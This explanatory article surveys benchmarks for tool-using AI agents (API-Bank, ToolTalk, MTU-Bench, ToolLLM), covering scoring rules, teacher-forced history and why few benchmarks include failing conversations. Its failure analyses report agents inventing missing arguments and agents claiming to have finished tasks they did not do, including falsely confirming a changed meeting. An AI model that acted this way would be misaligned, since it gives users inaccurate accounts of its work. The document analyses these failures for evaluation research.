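# Benchmarks for tool use and dialogue evaluation, and why few include failing conversations

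## Tool-using conversations, and what counts as a negative case

A tool-using assistant is a language model that can look things up and carry out tasks using other software, such as a calendar, an email account, a weather service or a shop's order system. The model reaches this software through functions, which programmers call APIs (application programming interfaces). Each function does one thing, such as finding an event or sending a message. A tool call is the model's request to run one of these functions with stated arguments. A model that talks to a user and makes tool calls is an agent.

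Researchers use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items with a scoring rule, to compare agents. Well-known examples for tool use include API-Bank, ToolTalk, MTU-Bench and ToolLLM, all from 2023 and 2024. In *When Users Are Happy but Agents Are Wrong*, Shourya, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out that existing benchmarks built around tool-using conversations contain only successful cases. Whether that is a defect depends on what the benchmark is for and on what "unsuccessful" means, since the word can describe several different kinds of case.

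### The parts of a conversation

Suppose that on Monday 7 December 2026 a user types, "Move my budget meeting to Thursday at 3 pm." This is the user turn. Before the user typed anything, the developer of the assistant gave the model a list of tool descriptions. Farn and Shin (2023), in *ToolTalk*, define a suitable pair: QueryCalendar, which finds events in a time range, and ModifyEvent, which changes an existing event. A tool description gives the function's name, a sentence or two on what it does, and the arguments it takes, with a note of which ones are required. A simplified description of ModifyEvent might look like this:

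```json
{
  "name": "ModifyEvent",
  "description": "Changes the start time of an existing event.",
  "arguments": {
    "event_id": "number, required",
    "new_start": "date and time, required"
  }
}
```

The user has not supplied an event_id, so the agent first looks for it by calling QueryCalendar for the current week. According to OpenAI's *Function calling* guide, the application around the model, not the model itself, executes the code and sends the output back to the model with the original prompt, the tool descriptions and the call. The model then either makes another call or writes its answer. Here the result lists two events on Wednesday: "Budget meeting", with event_id 417, and "Budget software training", with event_id 422. The agent calls ModifyEvent with event_id 417 and new_start 2026-12-10 15:00. The calendar returns a confirmation, and the agent replies, "Your budget meeting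 is now on Thursday at 3 pm."

In this exchange, the agent can resolve "Thursday" to 10 December only if it has today's date, which is why Farn and Shin attach a timestamp to every conversation in their benchmark. The two functions also carry different risks, because QueryCalendar only reads data while ModifyEvent changes something outside the conversation. Farn and Shin call functions like ModifyEvent action tools and count mistakes with them separately, reasoning that an unnecessary search does little harm while a wrong action can be impossible to reverse.

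Researchers on task-oriented dialogue were building systems that book tables and answer customers' questions many years before language models could call functions. *Evaluating Task-oriented Dialogue Systems* (Braggaar, Liebrecht and colleagues, 2023) reviews 122 studies of how to evaluate such systems. In the traditional design, one module interprets the user's message, a second updates the system's record of the conversation and chooses a response, and a third puts that response into words. The first module looks for an intent (the user wants a restaurant) and for slots, which are the details the task requires (the day, the time, the number of people). The best-known dataset, *MultiWOZ* (Budzianowski, Wen and colleagues, 2018), contains about 10,000 written conversations between pairs of people. One person played a tourist with a set goal and the other a clerk at an information centre (*Causal-aware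 Safe Policy Improvement for Task-oriented dialogue*, 2021). *Learning to Memorize in Neural Task-Oriented Dialogue Systems* (2019) reports that the dataset has 30 combinations of domain and slot and more than 4,500 possible values. With this dataset, researchers could score a system on whether it kept track of these values and whether the user got the booking.

OpenAI's *Function calling and other API updates* (June 2023) announced models trained to detect when a request needs a function and to write the arguments in a fixed format. Arguments serve much the same purpose as slots, but a developer can describe any function in a few lines, and the model receives the result of its call and can act on it. Farn and Shin note that the older datasets mostly lack this feedback and usually assume a single intent per message.

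### Three kinds of negative case

Now suppose the user types only, "Move my budget meeting." ModifyEvent requires a new time, which the user has not given, so the agent should ask for it. It may still search the calendar, but it should not call ModifyEvent with an invented time. This is a no-call case, a task in which the agent should ask, decline, or answer without a tool. The agent should decline if the user wants to move a meeting in a colleague's calendar that no available function can reach, and it should simply answer if the user wants to know what "tentative" means on an invitation. *A Desideratum for Conversational Agents* (Acikgoz, Qian and colleagues, 2025) gives the equivalent rule for a restaurant assistant, which should call the reservation function only once the user has specified a date, a time and a cuisine.

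Marking an argument as required does not solve the problem, because an invented date also satisfies the requirement. Farn and Shin found this behaviour in 2023 models, which sometimes called a tool prematurely, making up plausible values before the user had supplied the real ones. Premature calls occurred in 32% of the 50 turns that GPT-4 got wrong and 27% of the 67 that GPT-3.5 got wrong. The tendency varies between models. Anthropic's *Choosing a model*, written when Claude Sonnet 4.5 was current, recommended the larger Claude models for ambiguous requests because they ask for clarification when needed, and warned that the small Haiku models may infer missing arguments.

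The second kind of negative case is a tool-failure case, in which the tool returns an error, nothing, or a wrong result. In the calendar example, the request is now complete, but the calendar returns an error. What the agent ought to do depends on the error and on whether the model receives it at all. *Tools* (2026), a specification page for the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to software, distinguishes tool execution errors, which come back as an ordinary result with an error flag and a message, from protocol errors, such as a call to a function that does not exist. Under the specification, applications should pass execution errors on to the model and may also pass on protocol errors, which the model is less likely to be able to fix.

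Whether a failure is reported as a protocol error or an execution error determines whether the model can recover. In *Input Validation Errors as Tool Execution Errors*, fredericbarthelet (2025), a contributor to the standard, gives the example of a flight-booking function that rejects dates in the past. When the rejection was a protocol error, the model never received the reason, and the code editor Cursor would typically send the same faulty request three times. With an execution error, the model receives today's date and a message that the flight date must be in the future, so it can correct the request.

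The agent cannot fix some other faults, such as an outage of the calendar service. It should then tell the user that the service is down, as the assistant does in a sample reply in Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*, where it apologises that it could not retrieve the weather because the service was unavailable. The agent fails if it receives the error and still tells the user that the meeting is now on Thursday.

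A tool can also fail without an error flag. The calendar might return an empty list although the meeting exists, or a confirmation although it saved nothing. In the second case, neither the agent nor a later reader can detect the failure, because the conversation reads the same as a successful one. Only a record of the calendar's contents would reveal it. Shourya and colleagues ran into this problem when they constructed such conversations.

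In the third variation, the user's request is complete and the calendar works, but the agent passes event_id 422 instead of 417. The function runs without an error because 422 is a real event. The agent reports that the budget meeting is now on Thursday at 3 pm, and the user replies, "Great, thanks." But the agent has moved the software training, and the user will probably find out by missing the budget meeting on Wednesday. This is a failing conversation, which is a finished conversation labelled as having gone wrong. It is also a hard negative, a failing conversation in which the user is satisfied because the error is hidden from them. Many failing conversations are easier to recognise, for instance because the user writes "no, the other one" three times and gives up.

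To see the error, a reader has to compare the number in the second tool call with the list that the first call returned, because the messages between user and agent don't show it. A confirmation step, which OpenAI advised in 2023 for actions with real-world effects, would have helped only if it had shown the user the event's title.

A missing date or a broken calendar is a condition that a test designer sets up in advance, and the agent may handle it well or badly. Calling a conversation a failure is a judgement about its outcome, and that judgement depends on the labelling rule. Suppose the calendar is down, the agent explains this and suggests a sensible alternative, and the user is annoyed. The agent has done nothing wrong, but the meeting has not been rescheduled. Shourya and colleagues label such conversations as negative, but a researcher interested only in the agent's conduct might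 well label them as positive.

### Agent benchmarks and evaluator benchmarks

An agent benchmark is a set of tasks used to score agents. In the meeting example, a task would consist of the request, the tool descriptions, the calendar's starting contents, and a way to recognise the right outcome, such as the correct call or the correct final state of the calendar. The agent under test produces everything else.

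An evaluator benchmark tests evaluators, which are people, programs or language models that decide whether a conversation went well. Good evaluators are useful to companies with too many conversations to read. Each item in the benchmark is a finished conversation with a known verdict. The evaluator gives its own verdict on each conversation, and its score reflects how often the two verdicts agree.

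Only the evaluator benchmark has to contain failing conversations. If every conversation in it were good, an evaluator could get a perfect score by answering "good" every time without reading anything. Such a benchmark can reveal false alarms (good conversations that an evaluator marks as failing), but not whether the evaluator detects failures. An evaluator benchmark needs good conversations too, because false alarms can't show up in a set that contains only failing ones.

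Agent benchmarks do not have this problem, because the agents being tested produce the failures themselves. All 78 of ToolTalk's conversations are correct as written, yet GPT-4 failed half of the 50 harder ones in 2023. A separate argument for including no-call and tool-failure cases is that if every request is complete and every tool works, agents get no credit for asking a question or admitting a fault. Covering those skills does not require finished conversations that went wrong.

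Developers of agent benchmarks seldom keep agents' failures as labelled conversations that could be used to test evaluators. Farn and Shin sorted the failing turns by type and published the percentages, but their benchmark consists of the correct conversations. Their procedure also never produces a complete failing conversation, because after each turn the test discards the agent's calls and continues from the recorded correct ones. An agent that moves the wrong meeting therefore starts the next turn as though it had moved the right one. A usable failing conversation would have to include what the user wrote after the mistake, and somebody would have to label it.

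### Accuracy, precision, recall and base rate

Four quantities describe how well an evaluator performs. The following invented counts are for an evaluator benchmark of 100 conversations, 20 of them failing.

| | Evaluator marks as failing | Evaluator marks as good | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Failing conversations | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Good conversations | 6 | 74 | 80 |
| Total | 18 | 82 | 100 |

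- **Base rate** is the share of conversations that are in fact failing: 20 out of 100, or 20%.
- **Accuracy** is the share of verdicts that are right: 12 plus 74 out of 100, or 86%.
- **Precision** is the share of the evaluator's "failing" verdicts that are right: 12 out of 18, or 67%. The other six are false alarms.
- **Recall** is the share of failing conversations that the evaluator finds: 12 out of 20, or 60%.

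Accuracy can be misleading when failures are rare. If 20 of 100 conversations fail, an evaluator that marks all 100 as good has an accuracy of 80%, but its recall on failing conversations is zero. If the collection contains no failing conversations, recall is zero divided by zero, which is undefined.

Precision depends heavily on the base rate. The same evaluator finds 60% of failures and raises a false alarm on 7.5% of good conversations. On 1,000 conversations of which only 20 are failing, it will again find 12 failures but raise about 74 false alarms, so its precision drops from 67% to 14%. An evaluator's precision on a benchmark therefore can't be carried over to a live service unless both base rates are known. In Shourya and colleagues' dataset, TRACE, 384 of the 566 conversations are failing, a base rate of 68%, which they chose in order to cover many types of error.

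Precision and recall can cause confusion because researchers use the terms differently. Some count good conversations as the positive cases, which gives the same verdicts in the table above a precision of 90% and a recall of 93%. In agent benchmarks, the terms often refer to tool calls rather than conversations. Farn and Shin define recall as the share of the correct calls that the agent made, and precision as the share of the agent's calls that were correct. By that definition, the agent that moved the software training scores 50% on both, because its search matches the reference but its calendar change does not.

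## Comparing tool calls with a recorded correct conversation: API-Bank, ToolTalk and MTU-Bench

The benchmarks API-Bank, ToolTalk and MTU-Bench score agents in much the same way. Each consists of reference conversations that contain the tool calls a good agent would make, and an agent scores well if its calls resemble the recorded ones. No person or language model has to judge the result, so the tests are cheap to run and the same calls always get the same score. What each benchmark measures depends largely on its rule for comparing calls, and the three rules differ a good deal.

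### What the three benchmarks contain

*API-Bank* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) contains 73 APIs for tasks such as managing accounts, schedules and smart-home devices, and 314 recorded dialogues with 753 calls to them. The APIs run as real code, but results from outside sources such as search engines are stored copies, so every agent receives the same answer.

The dialogues have three levels of difficulty, based on interviews with about 500 prospective users. At the first level, Call (214 dialogues), the prompt contains descriptions of the APIs that the agent needs. At the second, Retrieve+Call (50 dialogues), the agent doesn't know which APIs exist, so it has to send a few keywords to a search API, which compares them with all the descriptions and returns the closest one. At the third, Plan+Retrieve+Call (50 dialogues), the user makes one complex request and the agent has to work out a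 chain of searches and calls. In the published example, the user asks for a financial analyst's monthly salary after tax, so the agent has to find a salary function, call it, find a tax function and call that with the salary.

ToolTalk is smaller, with 50 hard and 28 easy conversations. Farn and Shin wrote 28 simulated tools in seven groups (accounts, alarms, calendar, email, messages, reminders and weather), which run on small databases of invented users and events. A hard conversation contains at least three tool calls. Each tool also has one easy conversation, which consists of a few turns of talk followed by a single call. The agent receives all 28 tool descriptions at once, as if the user had installed them all.

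*MTU-Bench* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) converted older task-oriented datasets, including MultiWOZ, into tool-using conversations. Each intent became the name of a tool, and its slots became the arguments. For example, the request "find a flight from charlotte to las vegas" became a call to a Flight tool with a from_location and a to_location. Where a dataset had no labelled intents, GPT-4 made up a suitable tool. The tools have no code behind them, so GPT-4 also wrote their results, working backwards from the assistant's original reply. If the reply contained a phone number, the result had to contain it too. If the assistant had found nothing, GPT-4 wrote an empty result, and if the assistant was still waiting for information, it wrote a time-out error.

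The MTU-Bench test set has 431 dialogues: 203 normal, 163 hard and 65 on topics that do not occur in the training set. In the first version of the paper, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024) gave the size of the whole collection as 159,061 dialogues in a comparison table but 54,798 in the text. The 2025 version has 54,798 in both places. The test set is the same size in both versions.

Wang and colleagues chose the hard dialogues for six sources of difficulty:

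- a call with more than six arguments
- a tool with a meaningless name, such as "eee" for booking a dentist
- an argument that accepts only certain values, such as "cheap", "moderate" or "expensive"
- a request that none of the available tools can fulfil
- a single turn that needs more than four tools
- an argument that the agent has to take from an earlier turn

The request that no tool can fulfil is a no-call case, so MTU-Bench does contain some negative cases, though no failing conversations.

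### Restoring the recorded history after every turn

To run such a test, a program cuts the reference conversation at each user turn. The agent receives everything up to that point and makes its calls. The program stores the calls for scoring and then goes on to the next user turn, with the recorded conversation as the history. Farn and Shin published the procedure for ToolTalk as an algorithm, which in simplified form looks like this:

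```
history = []
predictions = []
for turn in reference_conversation:
    add turn.user_message to history
    current_turn = []
    step = agent(history + current_turn)
    while step is a tool call:
        run the call and attach its result
        add step to current_turn and to predictions
        step = agent(history + current_turn)
    add turn.reference_calls to history
    add turn.reference_reply to history
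```

The agent's own calls only ever go into `current_turn`, which the program empties at the start of the next turn.

Suppose the agent should move the budget meeting from Wednesday to Thursday at 3 pm but moves the software training instead. The user then asks for a reminder an hour before the budget meeting. The restored history shows the meeting on Thursday, so the agent sets the reminder for Thursday at 2 pm and gets full marks for that turn. In real use, the meeting would still be on Wednesday and the reminder would come after it.

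Within a turn, the agent does see the results of its own calls. If the calendar returns an error, the error goes into `current_turn` and the agent can try again before it replies. Agents in ToolTalk can therefore recover from errors that a tool reports immediately, but not from mistakes that come to light only when the user objects.

The other two benchmarks also rely on recorded history. *ToolTurns* (2026), a benchmark for multi-turn tool use, lists the user interaction in API-Bank as "annotated dialogue context" and in ToolTalk as fixed user turns. *ToolWeave* (2026) describes its own API-Bank evaluation as "teacher-forced", the usual machine-learning term for giving a model the correct earlier steps instead of its own. On MTU-Bench, Wang and colleagues concede that a correct later turn "does not account for the cascading effect of previous errors".

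Restoring the recorded history before each turn makes sense because the recorded user's next message fits only if the previous turn went as recorded. If the agent asks "Which budget meeting do you mean?" where the reference agent moved the meeting, the recording contains no answer. A person or a second language model would have to play the user, and then two agents would no longer face the same conversation. Restoring the history also keeps a mistake in the first turn from affecting the measurement of the other turns, which makes it easier to see which kinds of request an agent handles badly. However, the test measures only an agent's next step from a correct starting point, not how it handles a whole conversation.

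### When a predicted call counts as correct

In API-Bank, a call counts as correct if it has the same effect as the recorded one. The program starts from the default databases and checks whether both calls make the same queries or changes and return the same result. The score is the number of correct calls divided by the number of predictions. The prompt instructs the model to generate an API request, so at the first level the model does not have to decide whether a call is appropriate.

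Farn and Shin use a different rule for each type of tool. For tools that only read data, the agent's call matches the reference call if both return identical results, even if their arguments differ. A search for "budget" and a search for "budget meeting" are equivalent if they find the same event. Each action tool has its own function for comparing arguments. An email to three people may list them in any order. If the reference call leaves an optional argument empty, the agent can put anything there. For free text such as the body of a message, a small language model, DistilBERT, converts both versions into vectors, and their cosine similarity must be above 0.9.

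MTU-Bench has a stricter rule because its tools do not run, so it can compare only tool names and arguments. Its examples of GPT-4's errors include a request to fly from London to "NYC". GPT-4 passed "nyc" as the destination, but the reference had "New York", so the call was marked wrong. Another user asked for an "affordable" flight, and GPT-4's call was marked wrong because it left out the seating class, which the reference gave as economy. On single-turn requests that need one tool, GPT-4 chose the right tool 96% of the time but supplied the right arguments only 52% of the time. Some of that gap must come from reasonable arguments that differ from the reference.

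All three rules treat the recorded calls as the only good way to do the job. In ToolTalk, an agent could also move the budget meeting by creating a new event on Thursday with CreateEvent and removing the old one with DeleteEvent. The calendar would look right to the user, but the agent would fail because neither call matches the ModifyEvent call in the reference. API-Bank's rule about effects would not help, because it compares individual calls, not the final state of the calendar.

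Reference conversations can also contain mistakes. In API-Bank's example of the financial analyst, the tax function takes a salary of $100,000 and returns $70,000. The assistant then gives $70,000 as the *monthly* salary after tax, almost certainly without dividing by twelve. A comparison of tool calls would miss this error because the calls are fine and the mistake is in the reply.

Of the three benchmarks, only API-Bank scores replies. It uses ROUGE-L, which measures the overlap between two texts by the length of the longest sequence of words they share, in the same order but not necessarily adjacent. If the texts have m and n words and the longest shared sequence has k, a common version of the score is 2k/(m + n).

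If the reference reply is "Your budget meeting is now on Thursday at 3 pm", the same reply with "Friday" instead of "Thursday" shares nine of its ten words and scores 18/20, or 0.90, although it would make the user miss the meeting. The reply "Done, I've moved it to Thursday afternoon at three" is correct but shares only "Thursday" and "at", so it scores 4/19, or 0.21.

API-Bank's published results show the same weakness. At the first level, GPT-4 made more correct calls than GPT-3.5 (64% against 59%) but had a lower ROUGE-L score (0.37 against 0.46). Lynx, a small model that Li and colleagues trained on API-Bank's training dialogues, made only 50% of its calls correctly but still scored 0.43, probably because it had learned how the reference replies are worded. ROUGE-L is a poor measure of whether a reply is true or would satisfy a user.

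### From calls to conversations in ToolTalk

Farn and Shin combine the matches into four numbers. Let G be the reference calls, P the agent's calls and M the matches between them. Let A be the agent's calls to action tools and I the incorrect ones among those. Then:

- recall = |M| / |G|
- precision = |M| / |P|
- incorrect action rate = |I| / |A|
- success = 1 if recall is perfect and I is empty, and 0 otherwise

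The main result is the success rate, the share of conversations with a success of 1. Extra searches lower precision but leave success untouched.

As an example, let the user write, "Move my budget meeting to Thursday at 3 pm and let Priya know." The reference has three calls: QueryCalendar, ModifyEvent for event 417 and SendMessage to Priya. The agent makes five:

| | Agent's call | Type | Matches a reference call |
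|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | QueryCalendar for this week | reads data | yes |
| 2 | ModifyEvent, event 422 (the software training) | action | no |
| 3 | ModifyEvent, event 417 (the budget meeting) | action | yes |
| 4 | QueryUser, "Priya" | reads data | no |
| 5 | SendMessage to Priya | action | yes |

All three reference calls have a match, so recall is 3/3, or 100%. Precision is 3/5, or 60%. Three of the five calls are actions and one of these is incorrect, so the incorrect action rate is 33%. Because of the incorrect action, success is 0.

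Now suppose that in the second call the agent gives the wrong number for the budget meeting, 471. No event has that number, so the calendar returns an error. The agent corrects the number and continues as before. Recall is still 100% and precision still 60%, but the incorrect action rate falls to zero and success rises to 1, because Farn and Shin count an action as incorrect only if it ran without an error. (This condition is in the text of their paper but missing from the pseudocode next to it.) They make an exception for emails and messages with invalid recipients, where they ignore the error, presumably so that a message to an invented address still counts against the agent.

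The rule makes sense for users, since a rejected call changes nothing. But it makes the incorrect action rate hard to interpret, because an agent that is worse at using tools can have a lower rate. In one experiment, Farn and Shin removed the descriptions of the tools and their arguments, leaving only names and data types. GPT-4's success rate on the hard conversations fell from 50% to 34%, but its incorrect action rate also fell, from 25% to 13%. GPT-3.5 showed the same pattern. Farn and Shin suggest that the agents were less able to use the tools, so fewer of their actions ran at all.

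The scoring also gives no credit for repairs. If the agent in the first version of the example noticed its mistake and moved the software training back, that call would not match the reference either. Two of its four actions would then be incorrect, a rate of 50%, and it would score worse than an agent that left the training on the wrong day. Since ToolTalk does not score replies, an agent that makes all the right calls and then tells the user the wrong day still counts as successful.

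### From turns to conversations in MTU-Bench

MTU-Bench has several measures for whole dialogues, and most of them give partial credit. A turn scores 1 if the agent's tool use in it is correct and 0 if it is not. From these turn scores Wang and colleagues calculate:

- **Success rate (SR)**: 1 if every turn is correct, otherwise 0.
- **Averaged turn success rate (ATS)**: the share of correct turns.
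- **Soft averaged turn success rate (SATS)**: as ATS, except that a correct turn after a mistake earns less than 1. If the mistake was in turn i, a correct later turn j earns 1 − e^(−(j − i)).
- **Task process rate (TPR)**: how far the dialogue got before the first mistake.

If only the second turn of a five-turn dialogue is wrong, SR is 0 and ATS is 4/5, or 0.80. For SATS, the first turn scores 1 and the second 0. The third, one turn after the mistake, scores 1 − e^(−1), or 0.632. The fourth scores 0.865 and the fifth 0.950. The five scores sum to 3.447, so SATS is 3.447/5, or 0.689.

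The main text defines TPR as the ratio of the first incorrect turn, i, to the total number of turns, n, which would give this dialogue 2/5. The worked examples in the appendix use (i − 1)/n, which counts only the turns before the first mistake and gives this dialogue 1/5, or 0.20. They give a dialogue without mistakes a score of 1. The appendix version must be the intended one, because under the main text's definition a dialogue whose first mistake came in the last turn would score the same as a perfect one.

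The position of the mistake makes a large difference to some of the measures and none to others:

| Wrong turn (of five) | SR | ATS | SATS | TPR |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 1 | 1.00 | 1.000 | 1.00 |
| First | 0 | 0.80 | 0.686 | 0.00 |
| Second | 0 | 0.80 | 0.689 | 0.20 |
| Fifth | 0 | 0.80 | 0.800 | 0.80 |

SATS is meant to account for the effect of a mistake on later turns, which restoring the history removes. The agent did not have to continue from its mistake in turn two, so the formula reduces its marks for turns three to five as though it had. But the reduction is the same whether or not the later turns depend on the earlier one. In one of the paper's examples, an agent sets an alarm for 9 pm when the user asked for 9 am. It then loses 37% of the marks for a reminder to call John and 14% of the marks for an email to Sarah, though neither is related to the alarm.

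Wang and colleagues checked SATS against human opinion by asking five annotators to compare GPT-3.5 with LLaMA3-8B on 50 items. The correlation was 0.83 between SATS and the annotators, and 0.93 among the annotators themselves. This shows that SATS can distinguish a better agent from a clearly worse one, but ATS might have done so just as well, and the result is not evidence for the particular size of the reduction.

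Two further measures apply when a task needs several tools. Tool number accuracy (TN) is the number of tools in both the agent's list and the reference list, divided by the number of different tools across the two lists. If the reference has a web search and a translation, and the agent uses a web search, a music player and an alarm, one of the four tools is in both lists, so TN is 0.25.

Tool order accuracy (TO) is the length of the longest common subsequence of the two lists divided by the length of the reference list, multiplied by a factor that shrinks if the common part starts late. The factor is cos((π/2) × i/|P|), where i is the position at which the common part starts and |P| is the number of tools the agent used. The appendix counts positions from 1, so even an agent that uses exactly the right three tools in the right order scores only 0.866. The maximum would be 0.707 with two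 tools and 0 with one. The program used for the published scores seems to count from 0, because ToolLLaMA, an older model trained for tool use, has identical TN and TO scores in both multi-tool settings.

Even then, the same tool calls can get different scores. If the agent uses three correct tools in reverse order, each tool is a longest common subsequence of length one, and the score depends on which one the program picks. With the appendix's numbering, it could be 0.29, 0.17 or 0.

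### What happens when agents keep their own history

Researchers can test how much restoring the history hides by running the same tasks with and without it restored. Noorain, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) did this in *Invocation-Level Reliability of Tool-Using Agents*, using chains of one to eight calls. Each tool turned one number into another by a formula that the agent could not see. The agent had to choose the next tool according to whether the number was odd or even, and pass the number on. In one condition it received the correct earlier steps, and in the other it continued from its own.

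On chains of six calls, the small model llama-3.1-8b-instant made 57% of its calls correctly when given the correct history and 18% when given its own history. Allam-2-7b made 48% and 15% correctly. Both models lost a little under 70% of their accuracy to their own earlier mistakes. As the chains grew longer, accuracy declined much more slowly with the correct history than with the model's own, so context length can't explain the loss.

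Stronger models lost far less. The loss at six calls was 19% for llama-3.3-70b-versatile, and qwen3.6-27b had no loss because it made no mistakes in 298 calls with its own history. The tests were number puzzles with no user or real task, and the estimates for the larger models come from few examples. Still, recorded history probably raises scores most for weak agents, and more in long conversations than in short ones, so it may understate the difference between weak and strong agents.

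In the same experiment, the call that followed a wrong call was also wrong in all 580 cases. Noorain and colleagues show that the scoring rule made this result practically inevitable, so it isn't evidence that agents never recover from a mistake. After a wrong call, the agent has a different number from the one in the reference. It can't work out the reference number because it doesn't know the formulas, so every later call fails to match even if the agent follows the rules perfectly from then on.

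They then rescored the same outputs, giving credit for a call that continued correctly from the number the agent actually had. A mistake reduced the accuracy of later calls by 100% under the original rule, compared with 15% for llama-3.1-8b-instant and 32% for allam-2-7b under the new one, with wide margins of error.

Even if the older benchmarks let agents keep their own history, an agent that left the recorded path and then recovered would still count as a failure if the score came from a fixed list of reference calls. To measure recovery, the scoring has to take account of the agent's situation, for instance by checking the final contents of the calendar.

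### The mistakes agents made

Farn and Shin sorted the turns that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 got wrong into three types, by checking automatically which calls had no match:

| Type of failure | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5, no tool descriptions | GPT-4, no tool descriptions |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Premature tool call | 26.9% | 32.0% | 12.3% | 16.2% |
| Faulty planning | 53.7% | 42.0% | 71.2% | 60.3% |
| Incorrect call to the right tool | 19.4% | 26.0% | 16.4% | 23.5% |
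| Number of failing turns | 67 | 50 | 73 | 68 |

Faulty planning means that the agent left out a necessary tool or used the wrong one. For example, if a user wanted to send a message and change the calendar, the agent might only change the calendar. In the worst cases, the agent made no calls but said it had finished the task. A user is likely to miss this kind of failure, but ToolTalk detects it because the reference calls have no match.

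Incorrect calls to the right tool included writing 2 pm as "2:00" where the tool needed "14:00", and deleting a reminder the agent had just created. Without tool descriptions, both models tended to send badly formatted arguments, receive an error, repeat the same format and eventually give up. The automatic classification doesn't record why a call is missing, so it counts the calls they never made as faulty planning, which explains why the share of faulty planning rises.

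For GPT-4 on API-Bank, Li and colleagues attribute 68% of errors to failed searches for an API and 18% to calls in a format that the test program could not read, mostly because GPT-4 made several calls at once when the prompt allowed only one. The sample may have been as small as 28 errors, since all the percentages they give correspond to whole numbers out of 28. They use the term "API hallucination" whenever the name of the API differs from the one in the reference, so it includes cases where the agent picks an existing but unsuitable tool.

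MTU-Bench reports the largest number of errors, 2,781 by five models. Of these, 1,436 concern the choice of tools, 1,031 the arguments and 314 the output format. In choosing tools, the models made 782 extra calls, left out 511 and picked a wrong tool in place of the right one 143 times. Of the extra calls, 607 occurred in dialogues with several turns and several tools.

Some of these calls were reasonable. One user wanted a song from 2019 as the sound for a 3 pm alarm, and GPT-4 looked up the alarm before changing it. Wang and colleagues count the look-up as an error. In ToolTalk, it would have lowered precision without affecting success.

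### Scores from 2023 to 2026

The original papers have results for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, models that OpenAI has since replaced many times. The scores are of historical interest, but they do show how far the choice of measure affects the picture:

| Test | What the score counts | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| API-Bank, Call | correct calls | 59.4% | 63.7% |
| API-Bank, Retrieve+Call | correct calls | 38.5% | 37.0% |
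| API-Bank, Plan+Retrieve+Call | correct calls | 22.0% | 70.0% |
| ToolTalk, easy | successful conversations | 85.7% | 92.8% |
| ToolTalk, hard | successful conversations | 26.0% | 50.0% |
| MTU-Bench, normal, several turns, one tool | dialogues without an error | 1.9% | 29.6% |
| MTU-Bench, normal, several turns, several tools | dialogues without an error | 0.0% | 31.0% |
| MTU-Bench, hard, several turns | dialogues without an error | 0.0% | 0.0% |

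GPT-4 scored 70% on API-Bank's third level but only 37% on the second, which should be easier. Li and colleagues attribute the 70% to its ability to plan, but that doesn't explain the 37%. The third level's prompt contains a complete example of a search followed by a call, which may have helped with the step that GPT-4 most often got wrong.

The zeros on the hard part of MTU-Bench look worse than they are. GPT-4 handled about half of the individual turns in those dialogues correctly (an ATS of 56% with one tool and 49% with several), but never all the turns of one dialogue. The groups are also small. Only 31 hard dialogues have several turns and one tool, so a single success adds 3.2 percentage points. The 2025 version of the paper adds newer open models. Qwen2.5-72B got one of the 31 right, and a version of LLaMA3-70B that Wang and colleagues trained on their own data got five.

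Wang and colleagues also ran GPT-4 on part of ToolTalk and scored it with MTU-Bench's measures. Its success rate was 6.9%, whereas ToolTalk had reported 50% on the hard conversations and 93% on the easy ones. The selection of conversations was different, and the version of GPT-4 may have been too, but much of the gap probably comes from the scoring, since MTU-Bench requires every turn to be free of errors, while ToolTalk forgives unnecessary searches and failed actions.

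Researchers were still using API-Bank in 2025 and 2026, though often in altered form. *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools* (2025) replaces the original rule about effects with a requirement that tool names and arguments match the reference exactly. *ToolWeave* gives the agent the tools it needs at the second level, which removes the search that made this level difficult. In its main experiment, *Beyond Single-Shot* (2026) hides every tool except the search function, so a call counts only if the agent has found the API first. *Looped Language Models Improve Compositional Tool Calling* (2026) uses items that need a single call and relies on other benchmarks for longer chains. API-Bank scores from these papers can be compared with each other, or with GPT-4's 2023 result, only after checking which tools the agent could see and what counted as a match.

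## Real APIs judged by a language model: ToolLLM and its successors

Comparing an agent's calls with a recording works only if the tools still behave as they did during the recording. That is easy to guarantee for a simulated calendar, but not for a commercial weather service. Qin, Liang and colleagues (2024) therefore used no reference conversations in *ToolLLM*. They collected more than 16,000 real APIs and had a language model judge each attempt to use them. They called the dataset ToolBench and the evaluator ToolEval, and they trained a small open model, ToolLLaMA, on ToolBench.

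### How ToolBench was made

The APIs come from RapidAPI, an online marketplace where developers offer access to their services. Qin and colleagues downloaded the descriptions of 53,190 APIs and discarded those that did not work, took too long, or returned error messages, which left 16,464.

ToolLLM then gave ChatGPT (a version of GPT-3.5) a few APIs at a time and asked it to write instructions that would need them. In one example from the prompt, which combines basketball news, cat facts and hotels, the user wants to name a newborn cat after Kobe and find a hotel for its birthday party. ChatGPT had to supply every detail the APIs require, such as an exact street or an invented company name. This produced about 197,000 instructions. Because ChatGPT wrote them to fit the tools, no-call cases occur mostly by accident, for instance when it invents an invalid email address.

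Next, ChatGPT tried to carry out each instruction with real API calls. At every step it wrote a short thought, called an API and received the response. It could end an attempt by calling one of two functions, "Finish with Final Answer" or "Finish by Giving Up".

In a single attempt, one early mistake can spoil the later steps. Qin and colleagues therefore used a depth-first search. When ChatGPT gives up on a branch, the program returns to an earlier step and prompts it with a list of what it has already tried there and an instruction to try a different action. The search stops at the first branch that reaches a valid answer. In a preliminary test, ChatGPT passed 35.3% of instructions with single attempts and 63.8% with the search. Repeating single attempts until they cost as much as the search raised the pass rate only to 44.5%.

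An agent can safely return to an earlier step if it has only looked something up, but it can't undo sending an email that way. The scores with search therefore apply to an agent that can retry freely, which an assistant with access to a real mailbox can't do.

Qin and colleagues kept only the 126,486 solution paths that passed, which excluded about 71,000 instructions, more than a third of the total. The search trees still contain the failed branches. ToolLLaMA learned only from the successful paths, but *Advancing Tool-Augmented Large Language Models* (2024) pairs them with failed branches from the same tree to teach a model which decisions to prefer. Failed branches still differ from failing conversations. They contain no user reactions, and ChatGPT may have abandoned a branch because a server was down, not because it had made a mistake.

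### ToolEval's rules for passing

An agent receives an instruction and, normally, the APIs that ChatGPT wrote the instruction for. ToolEval, which is ChatGPT prompted with a set of rules, then labels the attempt as pass, fail or unsure. It does this at least four times and uses the majority label. The pass rate is the share of attempts that pass.

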